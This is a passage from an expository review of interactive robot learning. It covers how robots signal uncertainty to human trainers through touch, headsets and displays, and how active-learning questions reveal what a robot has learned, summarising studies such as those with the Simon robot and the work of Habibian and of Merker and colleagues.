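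*RUMI* also tested a touch signal in a simulated packing task. When the simulated gripper touched an object, a small brake locked the operator's handheld gripper. The operator could then squeeze harder to set the grip force. One object was a light bulb that broke at 10 newtons. Operators held it with an average force of 5.7 newtons with the brake and 18.5 newtons without it. A policy trained on demonstrations with the brake packed the bulb successfully in 94% of attempts, while a policy trained on demonstrations without it never did. With a heavy block, both policies succeeded almost every time. Without the brake, operators could set only the gripper's width and not its force, so the difference may come from the controls as well as the touch signal.

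*RoboPocket* (2026) uses a phone to show what a policy would do, without needing a robot present. The phone tracks a handheld gripper and sends its camera images to a server, which returns the policy's predicted movement for the phone to display. The person can look for situations where the prediction is wrong and demonstrate the right movement, without a robot having to make the mistake first.

### Choosing a display for a trainer

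| Display | What it can convey | Where the trainer looks | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Many details, such as waypoints, confidence and past results | Away from the robot | Pauses to read the screen |
| Headset | Many details, drawn at the places they refer to | At the robot | Weight and discomfort |
| Wristband | That the robot is unsure now | At the robot | Interruptions, and a device to wear |
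| Pouches on the arm | One to three levels of uncertainty | At the robot | Hands must stay on the arm |

There is little evidence on workload. Participants in the experiments with the chair and the wrapped pouches reported how easy the signals were to understand or how well they could focus, but these experiments did not use a standard measure of workload. Tornberg and colleagues measured workload, but in people steering a robot rather than teaching one.

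A monitor or headset can show where the robot plans to go, which a single squeeze cannot. But the trainer has to be looking at the right part of the display at the right time. A squeeze, like Nexi's alarm, gets the trainer's attention wherever they are looking. Touch and augmented reality worked better together than separately, probably because the squeeze can prompt the trainer to look and the markers can then show what the problem is.

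Pouches on the robot's arm suit a person who guides the arm by hand, but a trainer with a remote control usually stands apart from the robot. A wristband would suit that trainer better, and a remote that vibrates when the robot is unsure might too. Either could still encourage people to press a button just to stop the signal, as the uncertainty graph may have done in Tetris. Basing the signal only on the robot's state could help prevent this, because a press would not immediately switch the signal off.

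Looking away also does more harm when the person gives rewards than when they demonstrate. A demonstrator who pauses to read a monitor produces a worse recording, but the recording is still linked to the right movement. A trainer who looks at a monitor for a full second and then presses −1 for the last movement they saw will punish the wrong one. Nexi's credit rule, for example, would assign that press to whatever the robot did while the trainer was reading the screen.

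## Can a robot's questions reveal what it has learned?

A trainer has to keep checking a monitor, but a robot can ask a question when it needs an answer. The question also gives the trainer information about what the robot has learned. If the table-clearing arm asks whether a glass belongs on the left or the right of the sink, the trainer can tell that the arm has not yet learned which side to use.

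In active learning, the learner chooses which examples a person should judge. The usual aim is to learn from fewer examples, but these choices also give the person some idea of what the learner has learned. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010), Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz set out to use this side effect with Simon, a humanoid robot at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

Simon's software keeps a list of every rule that fits the examples and asks about the case that splits those rules most evenly. Suppose the teacher wants Simon to learn "red", and has said yes to a small red circle and no to a small green circle. Four rules still fit: red; red and small; red and circular; and red, small and circular. Two of them include a large red circle and two exclude it, so if Simon asks about one, either answer removes half the list. A teacher who hears this question can infer that Simon hasn't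 learned whether size matters. A question about a small red square would also halve the list, but it would show that Simon hasn't learned whether shape matters, so each question reveals only part of what Simon has yet to learn.

### Teaching Simon

Nine people taught Simon four patterns, each made of two paper shapes, such as a small circle above a large one for a "snowman". Simon could not yet speak its questions, so it used gestures to ask whether the teacher could swap in a particular kind of shape. It pointed at one of the two shapes, looked at a group of shapes on the table and lit its ears in a colour. Two of the nine people saw no such gestures, and only two of the other seven understood them as questions. One other interpretation was that red ears meant Simon was angry.

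| Teachers | Number | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the questions | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no questions | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Misread the questions | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

These groups are far too small for a statistical test, and one of the two people who understood the gestures did so only at the third pattern. Still, a misread question may be worse than no question. About 30% of the examples from people who misread the gestures gave Simon no new information, compared with 16% from people who saw no gestures. Chao and colleagues suspect that the gestures made people think Simon was keeping track of the examples, so they stopped keeping track themselves.

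Both teachers who understood the questions wanted more control over the lesson. One followed every request and taught all four patterns perfectly, but became "skeptical" when Simon stopped asking. This teacher then added tests and examples that Simon didn't need. The other teacher sometimes wanted to "disobey" Simon and sometimes gave in out of "pity". The two teachers who saw no questions wished they could find out what Simon didn't understand.

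*Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) describes a larger experiment, in which 24 people taught a version of the robot Simon that could speak. Each person first taught Simon one pattern while it asked no questions. They then taught it three more patterns. Simon asked a question after every example of one pattern, only under certain conditions for another, such as after an uninformative example, and only when the person requested it for the last.

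Without questions, only six of the 24 people taught the pattern exactly, and people overestimated what Simon had learned. With questions, Simon learned significantly better, and people's estimates were closer to the truth but too low. People kept teaching after Simon had finished learning, so the questions saved no significant time. The session without questions always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *EgoAsk* (2026), on teaching household robots about people's own objects, also warns that questions can improve learning without reducing the teacher's effort.

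Constant questions significantly reduced people's sense of control. When they had to choose between requesting questions and letting Simon ask them under its own conditions, two thirds preferred to request them. But some participants forgot to do so.

### Which questions do people find good?

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three kinds of question. In a label query, the robot performs a movement and asks whether it was right, much as a TAMER robot waits for +1 or −1. In a demonstration query, it sets up a starting position and asks the person to show the rest. In a feature query, it asks about one aspect of the task, such as whether height matters.

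The researchers first studied how people ask questions by having 12 people learn four tasks from short videos. Each person asked roughly 41 questions. Of these, 82% were feature queries, 14% were label queries and 4% were demonstration queries. Then 18 people taught the robot Simon three kitchen skills and answered its questions.

| Kind of question | Simon's question | Average time to answer | Voted smartest | Voted easiest to answer |
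|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

The smartness ranking was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the ease ranking was not (p = 0.21). Cakmak and Thomaz wrote the questions in advance and tied each kind of question to one skill, so a preference for feature queries could partly reflect the particular questions they wrote about pouring soda.

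A feature query is more transparent than a label query because it names what the robot is unsure about. After a label query, the teacher has watched a whole movement and must guess which part was in doubt. A question's wording can also show how confident the asker is. People who said "I can use either hand, right?" expected a yes, and Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that a robot could use the same form.

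### Questions chosen for the person as well as the robot

A robot that learns from preferences normally asks about the pair of movements with the highest information gain, which is the amount by which it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty:

I = H(θ) − E[H(θ | q)].

Here θ stands for the person's preferences, q for the answer, and H for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that this formula ignores what the person will conclude from the pair of movements. They assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble what it has learned. People then think the robot is sure about whatever both movements do the same way and unsure about whatever they do differently.

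To put this into numbers, the software describes what the robot has learned by a list z*. For each feature of the task, z* holds the average value the robot would produce if it started work now, and the standard deviation. The software calculates the same averages μ and standard deviations σ for the two movements in a question Q. The better they match a given z, the more likely the person thinks it is that a robot with that knowledge would ask Q:

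P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²).

From this and the last few questions, the software estimates b(z*), the probability that the person would assign to the robot's true state of learning. It then asks the question that maximises

I + λ · b(z*),

where the designer's choice of λ sets how much the person's understanding counts.

Suppose the table-clearing arm is certain that it should pick up the glass before the plate, but gives even odds to putting it on the left or right of the sink. If we score the glass as 0 and the plate as 1, and left as 0 and right as 1, then z* has an average of 0 and a deviation of 0 for the object, and an average of 0.5 and a deviation of 0.5 for the place. Assume also that the person answers without mistakes and cares more about the object than the place.

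| The two movements | Information gain | Match with z* |
|---|---|---|
| Glass to the left, or glass to the right | 1 bit | exp(0) = 1 |
| Plate to the left, or plate to the right | 1 bit | exp(−1) = 0.37 |
| Glass to the left, or plate to the right | 0 bits | exp(−0.5) = 0.61 |

The last pair teaches the arm nothing, because the person will choose the glass wherever it goes. The other two pairs are equally informative, so a robot that considers only information gain could pick up the plate both times. The trainer would then think the robot had learned to start with the plate. With the added term, the arm picks up the glass both times and varies only where it puts the glass.

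### What people understood from the questions

Habibian and colleagues first ran an online survey of 50 people. They showed each person three questions at a time from a robot arm that was unsure about one or two of three features. People correctly judged which features the arm was unsure about from the questions alone. All the questions were chosen to be revealing, so the survey does not show whether people would misread ordinary ones.

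Two studies, each with ten people, made that comparison on a physical robot arm. In one, people answered eight questions for each of three tasks. They rated the combined questions as easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen for information alone. Their ratings of how well the arm had learned did not differ significantly, although a study of ten people could easily miss a small difference.

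In the other study, the researchers secretly prevented the arm from learning which cup to pick up. People who saw the combined questions noticed that it had learned where to put the cup but not which one to pick up. People who saw the purely informative questions were unsure about everything. In a dish-stacking task, people could answer up to twelve questions and stop as soon as they thought the arm was ready. The arm was typically ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six with the combined questions but never became confident enough to stop with the informative ones.

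### Fewer questions, fewer chances to notice an error

A question that shows a person what the robot has learned can fail to help the robot learn, and the reverse is also true. For example, a robot arm that is unsure how high to carry dishes could show one movement that starts low and ends high, and another that does the reverse. The person can see that the robot is unsure about height, but both movements have the same average height, so the answer teaches the robot nothing. In simulations, a robot that chose questions only to reveal what it had learned improved about as slowly as one that asked at random. Questions chosen only to help the robot learn revealed no more to the simulated person than random ones. The method that combined both aims did well on both measures. However, the simulated people interpreted questions using the same model that the robot used to choose them, which favours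 the combined method.

In the dish-stacking task, the robot arm had enough information after two to four answers, but its users needed about six questions to be convinced that it had learned. If it had stopped there, they would have been left unconvinced and had fewer chances to notice anything it had learned wrong. In the simulations, people who remembered only the latest question never got a better idea of what the robot had learned, but those who remembered three did.

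The combined method partly avoids this problem. As the robot learns, the information gain from any further question shrinks towards zero, so the other term determines what it asks. Its later questions show what it has learned, if someone is still willing to answer them.

### Naming what the demonstrations left out

Participants in the studies with the physical arm sometimes didn't know which part of a question to focus on. A robot can avoid this by saying what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses such explanations to repair a reward that a robot has inferred wrongly from demonstrations.

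Suppose someone guides an arm that carries coffee across a table. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pay little attention to a laptop, so the cup passes it at 10, 25 and 40 centimetres. Ordinary methods take this inconsistency as a sign that the laptop doesn't matter. The new method treats it as a possible gap in the teaching:

1. A language model removes features that a typical person would not consider necessary for the task.
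2. The software measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations. It compares this with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either attended to that feature or ignored it.
3. It picks the set of neglected features that best explains the variation.
4. The robot says, for instance, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.
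5. The software relearns the reward. It relies on the new demonstrations mainly for the named feature and on the old ones for the rest.

The last step uses a weight βᵢ for the attention the person paid to each feature. The probability of a demonstration τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is the value of a feature and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. If βᵢ is 0, θᵢ drops out of the formula, so the demonstration says nothing about whether the person cares.

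In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. When the initial demonstrations neglected one feature, it recovered the right reward faster than robots that asked about random features. When they neglected two, the size of the advantage depended on which two.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways. The robot requested demonstrations without guidance, after showing the movement it currently ranked highest, or after naming the neglected feature. The researchers scored the movements that each learned reward ranked highest, on a scale set by the range of true rewards. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed its movement and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance. The differences were significant, but small on that scale.

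The explanation achieved this partly because the software assumed, in that condition only, that people had focused on the named feature. When Merker and colleagues removed this assumption, the score with explanations fell by 0.017. When they applied it to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Showing people something helps more when the learning rule takes into account that they have seen it, as was also the case with Hoegerman and colleagues' display of a robot's guesses.

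People who had watched the robot's movement often misidentified the neglected feature, so watching a robot follow a wrong policy does not always reveal what is wrong with it. The explanation was not always clear either. When told that the robot was uncertain about its distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others kept the robot as far away as possible. Explanations did not significantly reduce workload. Five people preferred them, and five preferred to see the robot's movement.

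In October, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with preference questions about the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard method by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, choosing questions this way significantly improved what the robot learned, and so did explaining them. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

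### When the robot is wrong and has no doubts

A robot that asks only when it is unsure will not ask about a mistake it is sure of. If the table-clearing arm assigns 99% probability to the wrong side of the sink, its uncertainty about the side is only 0.08 bits, and no question about it can be expected to gain more information than that. The arm will ask about something else, and the trainer may take its silence about the sink as a sign that it has learned the correct side.

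The May 2026 method, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, catches one kind of confident error. An ordinary learner would conclude from the scattered distances that the laptop is unimportant, and the check on variation shows that this conclusion is doubtful. But the method doesn't catch consistent mistakes. If the person always reaches across the table the same way and the cup passes 15 centimetres from the laptop every time, the low variation looks like careful teaching, so the robot has no reason to ask. The method also cannot ask about a feature that is missing from its list or that the language model has removed. The study with the real arm did not test such failures, because the explanation always named the right feature.

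The October version can make a confident error harder to correct. After an explanation, the software assumes the person's answer concerns only the features the explanation named, so the answer gives no direct evidence about the others. If the robot has wrongly classed the laptop as a feature it has learned well, the person's answers about the height of the cup won't change that.

Habibian and colleagues' revealing questions are more promising here, because the robot keeps showing what it has learned even when it is no longer unsure. If the arm were certain that the glass belonged on the wrong side of the sink, it would put the glass there in both movements, and the trainer could see the mistake. But the trainer could answer only with one of the two movements or "I don't know", so the method would also need a way to reject both. The studies did not test this case, since their robot had failed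 to learn something rather than confidently learned it wrong.

A robot can also check whether any of its possible explanations fits what the person does. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the software estimates how well its known features account for a person's input. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the software stops adjusting the reward and starts learning a new feature. This can expose an error in something the robot had treated as certain, but only after the person has noticed a problem and stepped in.

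Even then, the robot may misread the feedback. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a wrong set of explanations can fit the human input fairly well, so that the software treats its own error as slight noise in the input. Suppose the table-clearing arm classes every glass as empty, and the trainer slows it down only for the full ones. If one glass in twenty is full, "carry glasses quickly" fits the other nineteen, and the software may treat the one correction as the trainer's mistake.
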